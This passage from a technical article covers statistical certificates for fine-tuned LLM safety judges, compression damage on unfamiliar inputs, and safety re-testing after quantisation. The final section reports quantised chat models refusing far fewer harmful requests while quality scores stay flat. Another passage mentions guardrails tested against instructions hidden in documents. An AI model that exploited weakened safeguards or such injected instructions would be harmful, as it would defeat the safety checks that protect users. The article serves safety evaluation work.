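| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within 2 points of the test risk, so a better bound could lower them only slightly, but on Egida they are 19 to 24 points above it. The other two datasets fall in between, with certificates of 25.8% to 30.5% on OpenAI Moderation and 17.8% to 32.2% on Aegis.

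The judges with vacuous certificates made the fewest errors. LoRA's test risk was lower than LoRA-GT's in every row, by 3 to 9 points on Egida and 2 to 7 on BeaverTails. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because the team reported the LoRA setting with the lowest test risk and the LoRA-GT setting with the tightest certificate. Egida's test set is small enough that one conversation changes the score by half a point, but LoRA's advantage is too consistent to be noise. Most of the difference was present before quantisation, so that part comes from training so few parameters, not from rounding them.

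The certificates for LoRA-XS, which trains a small matrix for each weight matrix, depended heavily on the amount of data. They were between 96% and nearly 100% on Egida, but between 21% and 24% on BeaverTails. BeaverTails has 300,567 examples, so a description of a few thousand bits is short by comparison.

Adapter size mattered more than base model size. The smallest judge, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, had a tighter certificate on BeaverTails than Llama Guard 3 8B. Because the base model adds no bits, a larger one tightens the certificate only if it lowers the empirical risk.

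These results don't include a judge with no adapter. Such a judge is chosen in advance, so its description length is zero and the square-root bound adds only 4.3 points to its measured error rate at n = 792. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unadapted Llama Guard 3 8B agreed with human raters 77.67% of the time on average. If its error rate on Lamb and colleagues' sample were similar, about 22%, its certificate would be about 27%, well below the 38.2% for the fine-tuned version. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared the judge with individual raters and left out answers the raters marked as uncertain, while Lamb and colleagues used majority votes. But fine-tuning can improve a judge and still loosen its certificate, so it makes sense to certify the unadapted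 judge first.

Disagreement among human raters also limits how meaningful these error rates are, because a certificate counts every departure from the recorded label as an error. The human raters agreed with one another on 75.48% of Egida's responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 81.68% agreement on whether an answer was safe.

### Certifying the judge's confidence

Many systems use a judge's probability as well as its verdict, for instance to block a response if the probability of "unsafe" is above 90% and send it to a person if it is between 50% and 90%. To cover this use, Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the probability of "unsafe" and the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). If a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the response is unsafe and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it is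 safe. Lamb and colleagues get the probability from the model's next-token distribution by keeping only the permitted answers and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

A judge that always gives 0.5 has a Brier risk of exactly 0.25, so a useful certificate has to be lower than that:

| Dataset | LoRA-GT test Brier risk | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.118–0.141 | 0.307–0.337 |
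| OpenAI Moderation | 0.104–0.142 | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis | 0.118–0.182 | 0.142–0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.122–0.147 | 0.129–0.160 |

All of these certificates are non-vacuous because they are below 1, the maximum Brier risk. But the certificates for Egida, and for one judge on OpenAI Moderation, don't rule out that the judge does worse than always predicting 0.5.

Brier risk reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate safe responses from unsafe ones. In a calibrated judge, about 90% of the responses given a probability of 0.9 are unsafe. Calibration error can't exceed the total Brier risk, so the certificate limits it too, but only loosely. Even the best BeaverTails certificate, 0.129, would allow a typical gap of √0.129 = 0.36 between the judge's probability and the true frequency. Anyone who sets thresholds on the probability should measure calibration separately.

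### Functional distortion

Quantising an adapter affects its certificate by changing the empirical risk as well as the description length. Lamb and colleagues call the change in risk functional distortion:

distortion = risk of the quantised judge − risk of the judge before quantisation

When the loss is the plain error rate, the distortion on a sample is the number of correct answers that quantisation makes wrong, minus the number of wrong answers it corrects, divided by the sample size. If quantisation makes 40 of 1,000 answers wrong and corrects another 40, the answer flip rate is 8%, but the distortion is (40 − 40)/1,000 = 0. If it makes 60 wrong and corrects 20, the flip rate is still 8%, but the distortion is 4 percentage points. The distortion is negative when quantisation corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

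The bound depends only on distortion, so the answers that changed do not weaken the first judge's certificate. Anyone who relies on individual decisions still needs the flip counts.

### Two bits or four

The bound rises with both the empirical risk and the description length. Coarser quantisation therefore tightens a certificate when the shorter description lowers the penalty by more than distortion raises the empirical risk. Lamb and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for their Catoni-style bound:

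λ × distortion ≤ bits saved × ln 2

where λ is the best value for the judge before the change. For descriptions of a given length, λ grows roughly as √n, so the more examples there are, the less distortion a saved bit can offset.

The square-root bound makes the sizes easy to see. For Llama Guard 3 8B with one trained number per layer, LoRA-GT takes 80 bits at 2-bit precision and 144 bits at 4-bit precision. Including the bits that encode the file's length, the penalties in percentage points are:

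| Training examples | Penalty, 80 bits | Penalty, 144 bits | Saved by using 2 bits | Saved with four numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 (Egida) | 20.42 | 26.65 | 6.2 | 13.3 |
| 1,344 (OpenAI Moderation) | 15.68 | 20.46 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| 28,984 (Aegis) | 3.38 | 4.41 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 300,567 (BeaverTails) | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last column is for a larger adapter, whose file shrinks from 528 bits to 272.

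Lamb and colleagues measured the distortion of LoRA-GT adapters for all five judges and all four datasets. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Precision | Smallest scale that avoids clipping | Scale found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 bits | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 bits | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the better scale, going from 4 bits to 2 adds about 6.1 points of error on average. On Egida, the extra error cancels the saving for the smallest adapter and is less than half the saving for the larger one. On Aegis and BeaverTails, it is well above the saving for both adapters. Consistent with this, the measured certificates were tighter on average at 2 bits on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at 4 bits on Aegis and BeaverTails.

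The 6.5-point distortion is an average, and some 2-bit adapters did much better. The 2-bit adapters with the tightest certificates on Egida had test risks within about 1 point of their unquantised versions. On BeaverTails, the tightest certificate of all, 16.9%, was for a 2-bit adapter whose test risk barely changed (16.3% before quantisation and 16.2% after). Recording a choice between two precisions takes only one bit, so it is better to try both than to decide from the size of the dataset.

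Searching for a better scale is also worth trying, but it doesn't always help. At 2 bits, it tightened the bound for 40 of 60 adapters and loosened it for 19. The bound can loosen because a smaller error in the adapter's values doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers.

### Holding out a test set instead

A simpler way to certify a judge is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count its errors on them. The judge is fixed before anyone looks at those examples, so its description length doesn't matter.

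Suppose we hold out 79 of Egida's 792 examples, and a LoRA-GT judge trained on the rest gets 12 of the 79 wrong, or 15.2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 29.0% on the judge's true error rate. The coin-based KL formula, with ln(1/β) in place of C, gives 26.7%. An exact calculation gives 23.5%, the highest error rate at which 12 or fewer errors in 79 would happen at least 5% of the time. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for Egida, which used all 792 examples, were 36% or more.

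Holding out data also makes it possible to certify the more accurate judge, an ordinary LoRA adapter, because the bound is calculated the same way whether an adapter has 80 bits or millions. If the LoRA adapter made 7 errors on the same 79 examples, an error rate close to LoRA's test risk on Egida, the exact bound would be about 16%.

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with the KL version of the held-out bound, varying the share of data held out from 0.1% to 50%. Their certificates were tighter when the share was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida, where 0.1% of the data is less than one example. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

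This agrees with earlier work on very small samples, where holding out data should hurt most. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) built artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples and optimised both the learning method and the bound for the tightest possible guarantees. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the KL version of the held-out bound but looser than the exact version.

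The description-length certificate still has two advantages over a held-out set. Every example can be used for training, which matters if 79 more examples would noticeably improve the judge. The certificate also holds for all adapters at once, so the engineer can compare many of them on the same sample, which adds only a few bits to the description length. To choose the best of 20 candidates with a held-out set, the engineer must either allow each one a failure probability of β/20 or use a second held-out set for the final choice.

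Choosing a judge by its certificate can give a less accurate one, because the method favours short descriptions over accuracy. Lamb and colleagues compared nine LoRA-GT settings for Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida. The setting with the tightest certificate (39.4%) had a test risk of 20.4%, while the one with the lowest error on held-out data had a test risk of 16.8% and a certificate of 56.8%. Over all four datasets, the difference in test risk was small, at 21.7% when choosing by certificate and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error.

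Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound does not help explain why a model generalises, since two adapters with the same held-out error get the same bound however complicated they are. That is a good reason to study description length, but it matters less to someone who only has to show that a particular judge works.

Held-out data can also be used to certify the share of attacks that a judge misses, which is the error that matters most. Total error counts a missed attack and a blocked harmless request equally. About 55% of BeaverTails' labels are "unsafe", so a judge could miss 30% of the unsafe responses and still have a total error of 16.9%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies the share of missed attacks for general-purpose models that follow a written prompt, with no fine-tuning. Its simpler method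 writes 20 candidate prompts using training data and computes an exact bound for each on held-out attacks, dividing the failure probability by 20. Among the prompts whose bound is below the chosen limit, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

With a limit of 20% and 90% confidence, GPT-4o mini using the chosen prompt missed 12% of the attacks in a test of instructions hidden in documents, and let through 86% of the harmless inputs. With the starting prompt, it missed 60% and let through 90%. In four of twelve settings, the method found no prompt it could certify. A second method, which uses limited feedback from the held-out set to write better prompts, succeeded in all twelve.

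Another option is to certify only the verdicts on which the judge has low uncertainty. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for judges that check whether an answer is correct. It uses held-out human labels to set an uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen limit with high probability. When uncertainty is above the threshold, the judge searches the web, and if uncertainty is still too high, it passes the case to a person. The guarantee doesn't limit how many cases people must review.

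For most teams with at least a few hundred labelled examples, a held-out set is a better choice than a description-length certificate. It gives a tighter bound on a more accurate judge and takes less work. The certificate is worth computing when there are too few labels to hold any out.

### Conditions for the certificate

**The generator and prompts must stay the same.** The certificate covers conversations from the same distribution as the sample. The sample can include deliberate attacks, as Egida does, but the certificate then holds only for conversations with the same proportions of attacks. A new model behind the chatbot, a new system prompt or a different sampling temperature changes the distribution. The BeaverTails certificates are for judging responses by the 2023 model Alpaca-7B, so they don't apply to responses by a current model. For a new generator, the engineer has to label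 a new sample and run the same judge on it. Because the adapter was fixed before that sample existed, the simple held-out bound applies, and it doesn't depend on the adapter's description length.

The responses can come from a mixture of generators, but the certificate then covers only the average risk across the mixture. If ten generators supply equal numbers of responses, an overall risk of 15.8% could mean 50% on one and 12% on each of the others.

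**The examples must be independent.** This is doubtful for BeaverTails. According to Ji and colleagues, its 333,963 labels cover only 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs from 16,851 prompts, so each pair has more than three labels on average, given by different people. Lamb and colleagues count each label in the training set as a separate example. If each distinct prompt counted as only one independent example, n would be about 15,000 instead of 300,567, and the square-root penalty for the 80-bit adapter would rise from 1.0 to 4.7 points. The certificates would still be useful, but no longer within 2 points of the test risk. The test risk may also be too low if labels for the same pair appear in both the training and test sets.

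**The base model must not depend on the sample.** If the developers had trained the base model on these examples, it could have memorised the answers without adding to the bit count, and the certificate would be invalid. Training it on similar data is fine. Lamb and colleagues say that they know of no overlap with the judges' training data, but outsiders can't check this fully. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails among its evaluation benchmarks, which suggests that the developers kept at least those test examples out of training. Evaluation can still create some dependence if the developers used the scores to decide which version to release. OpenAI Moderation is the most exposed to this because it has only one set of examples, from which Lamb and colleagues took their training sample.

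**The deployed judge must compute the same function as the certified one.** A certificate applies to one fixed set of decisions. Changing the inference engine or the batch size can change some of them, as happened in the noise-floor experiments, so the engineer should measure the empirical risk with the production software. If that isn't possible, the engineer can extend the certificate to the deployed judge by adding a bound on how often it disagrees with the tested one, just as when extending a certificate from a compressed copy to its reference model.

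The evidence also covers only judges with up to 8 billion parameters. The adapters ranked in the same order on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron judge, from a third model family, with the TinyLoRA type tightest on all four datasets. Nobody has yet shown whether a few dozen 2-bit numbers can adapt a much larger judge with as little distortion.

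## Testing inputs unlike the fine-tuning data

A certificate limits a model's average loss on one distribution, and a mean divergence or flip rate is an average over one set of texts. Neither limits the damage on inputs that are rare or absent there. If users later send many such inputs, a compressed model that passed every earlier check can fail badly.

### When rare inputs become common

Suppose 1% of the conversations in a safety judge's fine-tuning data are very long. On ordinary conversations, the reference judge and its compressed copy are both wrong 6% of the time, with a mean total variation of 0.01 between them. On long conversations, the reference judge is wrong 10% of the time and the copy 60%, with a total variation of 0.50. The overall figures then depend on how common long conversations are:

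| Share of long conversations | Reference error | Compressed error | Difference | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 0.5 points | 0.015 |
| 10% | 6.4% | 11.4% | 5.0 points | 0.059 |
| 40% | 7.6% | 27.6% | 20.0 points | 0.206 |
| 100% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 50.0 points | 0.500 |

A test on 1,000 conversations from the original distribution would include about 10 long ones, and the copy would make about 5 more errors than the reference. This loss of about 0.5 percentage points is well within a tolerance of 2 points.

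A certificate has the same weakness. If the overall risk is at most B, the judge's error rate on a group that makes up a share s of the inputs is at most B/s. The tightest BeaverTails certificate was 16.9%, so the error rate on a group that makes up half of the conversations is at most 33.8%. But the judge could be wrong on every conversation in a group that makes up less than 16.9% of them. The certificate sets no limit for inputs outside the distribution, which Lamb and colleagues leave beyond the scope of their work.

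### Where compression damage concentrates

Research on image classifiers had already found uneven damage before large language models became common. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph. They then counted the categories whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy:

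| Compression | Overall accuracy | Categories with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 16-bit | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 |
| Half the weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |

At the threshold of p = 0.05, about 50 categories would count as significant by chance, so the 58 found at 16 bits are weak evidence of a real effect. The 170 found at 50% pruning are more than three times the chance level, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some categories did better than average after pruning, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

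The researchers also picked out the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Human reviewers judged that 44% of them required telling similar categories apart, compared with 9% of other images. The reviewers also found wrong or inadequate labels on 20% of them, so not every changed answer was a real error.

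Pruning reduced accuracy more on distorted images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy relative to the unpruned networks fell by 8% on images with altered brightness and by 40% on images with shot noise, a kind of random speckle.

Quantisation can make a model perform worse on unfamiliar inputs, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the method and the kind of shift. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit vision models kept almost all their accuracy on familiar images but lost much more on distorted images and images from other domains. *LoopQ* (2026) compared robot-control models before and after quantisation on the same altered tasks. With general-purpose 4-bit methods on two of the models, 3 of 56 comparisons showed a significant change, about as many as would be expected by chance. But a model quantised with a method designed for robot models lost 10.8 points when the camera's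 viewpoint changed.

### What a bound for new inputs would need

Some bounds do cover a change of distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers trained on a source distribution S and used on a target distribution T. If each input has the same correct answer under both, the simplest bound is

risk on T ≤ risk on S + total variation between S and T

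(The published version is looser, with twice the total variation, and has an extra term for correct answers that change.)

In the example above, moving from 1% to 40% long conversations gives a total variation of 0.39. The copy's risk on the new mixture is then at most 6.5% + 39% = 45.5%, while its true risk is 27.6%. Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. If the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones at all, the total variation is 1, and the bound is uninformative because it is at least 100%.

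The main bound in the paper replaces total variation with a quantity that depends on the models:

risk on T ≤ risk on S + ½d(S, T) + λ

Let H be the set of models being considered, such as all the adapters that a given code can describe. The rate at which two models in H disagree can differ between S and T, and ½d(S, T) is the largest such difference over all pairs of models in H. The term λ is the lowest sum of risk on S and risk on T that any single model in H achieves.

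Call that best single model h*. On T, a model h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate on T is at most ½d(S, T) higher than on S, where it is at most the sum of their risks on S. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Using it would take three things:

- **Unlabelled examples from both distributions.** Sampling error can be large. For an 80-bit adapter and 10,000 examples from each distribution, the formula in the paper adds about 159 percentage points. A union bound over all pairs of adapters lowers this to about 15.
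- **The pair of models whose disagreement changes most.** An exact search is generally impractical, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
- **A value for λ.** This takes labels from the target distribution, or an assumption that some model in H does well on both.

With labels from the new distribution, counting errors directly is easier than using the bound. For a model chosen in advance, 300 labelled examples give a Hoeffding margin of 7 percentage points, however different the two distributions are. The bound is more useful for explaining why, even if new inputs look similar to old ones, good performance carries over only if one model in the set can handle both.

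### A damaged adapter that compression improved

Compression can also remove harmful effects of fine-tuning. David and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on maths questions, each paired with its correct final answer but the worked solution to a different question. This lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then removed half of the adapter's rank directions and stored the rest at one bit per value. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning and close to the 83.2% of an adapter trained on the correct solutions.

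One explanation is that the update moved the model in a useful direction but went too far. Suppose we multiply the whole update by a number α, and accuracy follows the curve

accuracy = 77.6 + 46α − 100α²

The coefficients here are only illustrative, chosen to match the results. Accuracy is 77.6% with no update (α = 0), peaks at 82.9% when α = 0.23, and falls to 23.6% at full strength. It is higher than the base model's for any α between 0 and 0.46. One-bit rounding and removing directions both shrink an update, as in the method for estimating the behavioural rate, so they could bring accuracy closer to its peak.

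The researchers tested this explanation by changing the corrupted adapter in other ways:

| Version of the corrupted adapter | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 77.6% |
| Complete, 16-bit | 23.8% |
| Complete, 16-bit, shrunk to the size of its leading direction | 23.9% |
| Complete, 1-bit | 65.1% |
| Leading direction only, 16-bit | 42.8% |
| Leading direction only, 1-bit | 83.2% |
| All except the leading direction, 16-bit | 30.9% |
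| Random rank-1 projection, 16-bit | 80.1% |

The update's leading direction greatly reduced accuracy at 16 bits and full strength but improved it at one bit. Scaling down the 16-bit version by a suitable factor recovered most of the accuracy, so shrinkage explains most of the effect. The one-bit version was still slightly more accurate when the two were the same size, which shrinkage can't explain. Shrinking the complete update to the size of its leading direction did nothing, presumably because that direction already made up most of the update.

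Some directions of the update did more harm than others. David and colleagues split the update into 16 directions, ordered by strength, and tested every run of consecutive directions at full precision. In the Qwen models, the leading directions lowered accuracy sharply, the middle ones raised it and the last ones made little difference. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern on a small set of held-out problems, where the base model's accuracy was 25.0%. Runs that included the leading direction averaged 24.0%, while those that started between directions 2 and 9 averaged 28.7% to 31.8%. Shrinking intruder dimensions likewise reduced forgetting in LoRA models.

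Training an adapter at rank 1 from the start worked less well than training it at a higher rank and then compressing it. After compression to one direction at one bit, corrupted adapters trained at rank 1 reached about 60% accuracy, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached about 78% to 81%.

Compressing an adapter trained on corrupted data is a poor substitute for training on correct data, especially in small models. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the compressed corrupted adapter scored 25.0%, compared with 23.0% for the base model and 45.2% for an adapter trained on correct solutions. Mild compression, at 2 bits per value with every direction kept, did not improve any of three corrupted adapters. The corruption was deliberate and severe, and David and colleagues leave open whether ordinary mistakes in training data behave the same way.

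### The 72 off-task tests

The same study tested whether the repaired adapter preserved other abilities. It compared the Qwen base model, a clean adapter trained on correct solutions, and the compressed corrupted adapter on 72 tests. These were GSM8K itself, three similar sets of arithmetic problems, and 68 tests further from the training task. On seven mostly harder maths tests, the clean adapter kept 44% of the base model's accuracy and the compressed corrupted adapter kept 97%.

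This looks like strong evidence that compression protects general ability, but the individual scores suggest another explanation:

| Test | Score from guessing | Base | Clean adapter | Compressed corrupted adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (free answer) | about 0% | 58.5% | 49.5% | 59.0% |
| High school mathematics | 25% | 55.6% | 1.1% | 41.9% |
| AQuA-RAT | 20% | 40.2% | 5.9% | 39.4% |
| College mathematics | 25% | 51.0% | 17.0% | 47.0% |
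| Elementary mathematics | 25% | 70.1% | 18.8% | 69.3% |
| Abstract algebra | 25% | 47.0% | 32.0% | 51.0% |
| High school statistics | 25% | 69.0% | 44.9% | 67.1% |

Every test except MATH-500 is multiple choice. Random guessing would score about 25% on most of these tests, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the model rarely gave a valid answer. The multiple-choice tests required a letter within 32 tokens, but the clean adapter had learned to write out full solutions, so it probably ran out of tokens before giving a letter. On MATH-500, which allows free-form answers of up to 1,024 tokens, it kept 85% of the base model's accuracy.

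Scores in other subjects fit this explanation. The clean adapter lowered accuracy on high school physics, which often needs calculation, from 52.3% to 27.2%, but left marketing unchanged at 91.9%. David and colleagues don't report rerunning the tests with a longer limit or counting the answers that contained no letter, either of which would show how much of the loss was due to format. An answer without a letter is still a failure if other software expects one, but a different prompt or a longer limit may fix it.

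The comparison also can't isolate the effect of compression, because the two adapters differ in training data too. That would require compressing the clean adapter in the same way and running it on the same tests. David and colleagues compressed clean adapters only for GSM8K, where one-bit rounding lowered the score by 0.8 points on Qwen, 7.5 on Llama and 9.6 on Mistral. On the other tests, their only additional control was a clean adapter scaled to match the size of the compressed one. This scaled adapter also moved the model further from its base behaviour than the compressed one did, so size alone doesn't explain the difference, but the corrupted training data still might.

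The compressed adapter lowered some scores too, by 13.7 points on high school mathematics and from 29.2% to 23.7% on a test of moral scenarios. David and colleagues say their results don't establish a general link between shorter descriptions and better performance on new distributions.

### Compression across different abilities

The broader UniComp comparison by von Rad and colleagues found no general benefit. The table shows how much of the original model's score each compressed model kept:

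| Model | Method | Knowledge | Languages | Reasoning | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 100% | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 88% | 81% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wanda, half pruned | 84% | 73% | 40% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Distilled to half size | 95% | 76% | 61% | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
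| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, half pruned | 90% | 90% | 79% | 84% |

(The distilled model is Minitron-Width. The languages column covers a multilingual knowledge test and leaves out the bias test that von Rad and colleagues average with it.)

Pruning hurt reasoning most, but the smaller losses are less certain. The instruction-following test has only 300 prompts, so LLaMA's score of 89% with GPTQ has a 95% interval of 66% to 113%, which is consistent with no change. Its reasoning interval is 71% to 91%, which does indicate a loss. Qwen's reasoning interval with GPTQ is 89% to 109%, which is also consistent with no change.

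The knowledge scores are also inflated, because they count correct guesses as retained knowledge. LLaMA pruned with Wanda in a stricter pattern, with two zeros in every four weights, scored 27.6% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Von Rad and colleagues still report that it kept 61% of its knowledge across five tests. Counting only accuracy above guessing lowers this to about 33%.

The averages for other languages are hard to interpret without the English results. With GPTQ, LLaMA kept 88% of its accuracy in 14 other languages, but it kept only 90% in English on the same test, so most of the loss had little to do with language. Pruning with Wanda did affect other languages more, with 84% of accuracy kept in English and an average of 72% in the others.

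These results are consistent with the corrupted-adapter experiment. David and colleagues compressed only the adapter, so shrinking a harmful update brought the model closer to its undamaged base. Von Rad and colleagues compressed whole models, which can damage abilities learned in pretraining.

### How calibration data affects what survives

The sample text that GPTQ, Wanda and similar methods rely on is called calibration data. Abilities that this text doesn't exercise are more likely to suffer. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, compressed the same models with different calibration texts. These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B with 4-bit GPTQ:

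| Calibration text | Commonsense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 68.8 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Maths questions | 63.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Code questions | 62.8 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

Scores on each subject were highest when the calibration text matched that subject, for all four compression methods and both models. The language of the calibration text also affected scores. In another test of LLaMA3-8B with GPTQ, the maths score was 31.2 with English text but 16.7 with Japanese.

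The amount of calibration text can have large and erratic effects. Increasing the sample from 16 sequences to 128 lowered the code score of a GPTQ copy of Qwen from 57.7 to 34.0. Singh drew repeated samples from a single source, and the scores of GPTQ copies also varied between samples, so one compressed copy per calibration set isn't enough to measure the effect precisely.

For pruning, von Rad and colleagues found a similar benefit from matching the calibration text to the task. Calibrating on maths and science questions instead of general web text raised the GSM8K accuracy of a half-pruned LLaMA from 36.9% to 55.0%. With 4-bit AWQ, the same text gave no consistent benefit, and on Qwen it lowered GSM8K from 86.6% to 84.5% and HellaSwag, a commonsense test, from 79.6% to 54.7%.

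Average scores can hide these trade-offs. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of calibration text. Calibrating on higher-perplexity text tended to preserve more general ability but less ability in maths and code. Earlier studies that averaged scores across general tests had found that the choice of text had only modest effects.

A sensible starting point for calibrating the compression of a fine-tuned model is a mixture of text from the fine-tuning task and from any other uses the model must support. The tests should not include any of the calibration examples.

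### A test plan

The tests should include inputs that users are likely to send even if they were rare or absent in fine-tuning:

| Input group | Example for a model fine-tuned on school maths | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases in the fine-tuning data | Problems with unusual units | Accuracy within the group |
| Same task, new source | Another publisher's problems | Accuracy and answer flips |
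| Harder versions | Competition problems | Accuracy and answer length |
| New answer format | Multiple choice instead of full solutions | Invalid answers, counted separately from wrong ones |
| Other languages | Translations of the same problems | Loss compared with English |
| Long or multi-turn inputs | A problem late in a long conversation | Accuracy by length and number of turns |
| Imperfect text | Spelling mistakes and missing punctuation | Loss compared with the clean text |
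| Other abilities | Knowledge, code and following instructions | Accuracy compared with the base model |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies long contexts and multi-turn conversations as difficult shifts for language models.

Each group needs its own sample, because a random sample from the original distribution would contain too few rare cases. If 10% of answers flip and the tolerance is 5 points, about 340 questions give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. A tolerance of 2 points requires about 2,140 questions. With 20 groups and a 5% error rate, one false alarm is likely even if compression has no effect, so any group that fails should be retested on new questions.

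The engineer should test the base model, the reference model and the compressed copy on the same questions, as when measuring retained gain. If the engineer compressed the whole model, the test should also include a compressed base model. The engine must stay the same too, because *LoopQ* found that changing the engine alone could alter a model's performance on shifted inputs.

Comparing the compressed copy with the reference model shows how much of a loss is due to compression. Suppose the reference model scores 80% on familiar inputs and 60% on new ones, a drop of 20 points, while the compressed copy scores 79% and 52%. Compression lowers the score by 1 point on familiar inputs and by 8 on new ones, so it makes the drop 7 points larger.

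No list of test groups will cover every kind of input, so it is worth running both models on a random sample of real inputs after deployment. Only inputs on which their answers differ can change the accuracy gap between them. If the models disagree on 150 of 10,000 inputs, labelling those 150 is enough to find every input in the sample that compression changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The inputs that became wrong can then form new test groups.

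## Re-evaluating safety after compression

Developers often run their safety tests on the reference model and then serve a compressed copy. The two compute different functions, so a refusal rate measured on the reference model is only an estimate of the copy's. Whoever oversees the model, such as a safety team or an outside auditor, needs to know how much compression can raise or lower this rate. A copy might help with harmful requests that the reference model refused, or refuse harmless ones that the reference model answered.

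Most of the evidence concerns general chat models with up to 14 billion parameters, not models fine-tuned for a single task.

### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

Checking quality takes less work than checking safety, so one shortcut is to skip the safety tests when a compressed copy still writes well. Kadadekar (2026) tested this shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using 45 compressed copies of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Thirty-four of the copies used llama.cpp's formats at 2 to 8 bits, and the other 11 were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ.

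In nine copies, quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points while the share of harmful requests refused dropped by at least 10. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies. These are some of the worst cases, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer:

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
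| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to make it much better, so a rise of 8 points suggests that BERTScore is a poor measure of quality here. A harder test of ability might have flagged some of these copies. The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are labelled. With a judge model's labels, refusals changed by at most 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, and at least one of the nine copies would not have met the 10-point threshold. Even so, the larger losses are far too big to come from labelling errors.

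Kadadekar also reports that each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six models would all show the same sign only about 3% of the time if quality and safety were unrelated. The result does count against a strong link that holds for every model.

It may still be possible to screen copies with less testing. Kadadekar scored each copy by how much the openings of its refusals had changed, such as whether it had stopped using its standard first words. Using this score, Kadadekar flagged all nine copies, and one borderline case, for full safety testing, and cleared 23 of the 45. But the score was calibrated on these same copies, so it needs testing on new models before anyone relies on it.

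### Is 4-bit quantisation more than noise?

Any small change to the weights might disturb a model's refusals, whether or not it comes from rounding. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether the particular pattern of rounding errors matters, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them.

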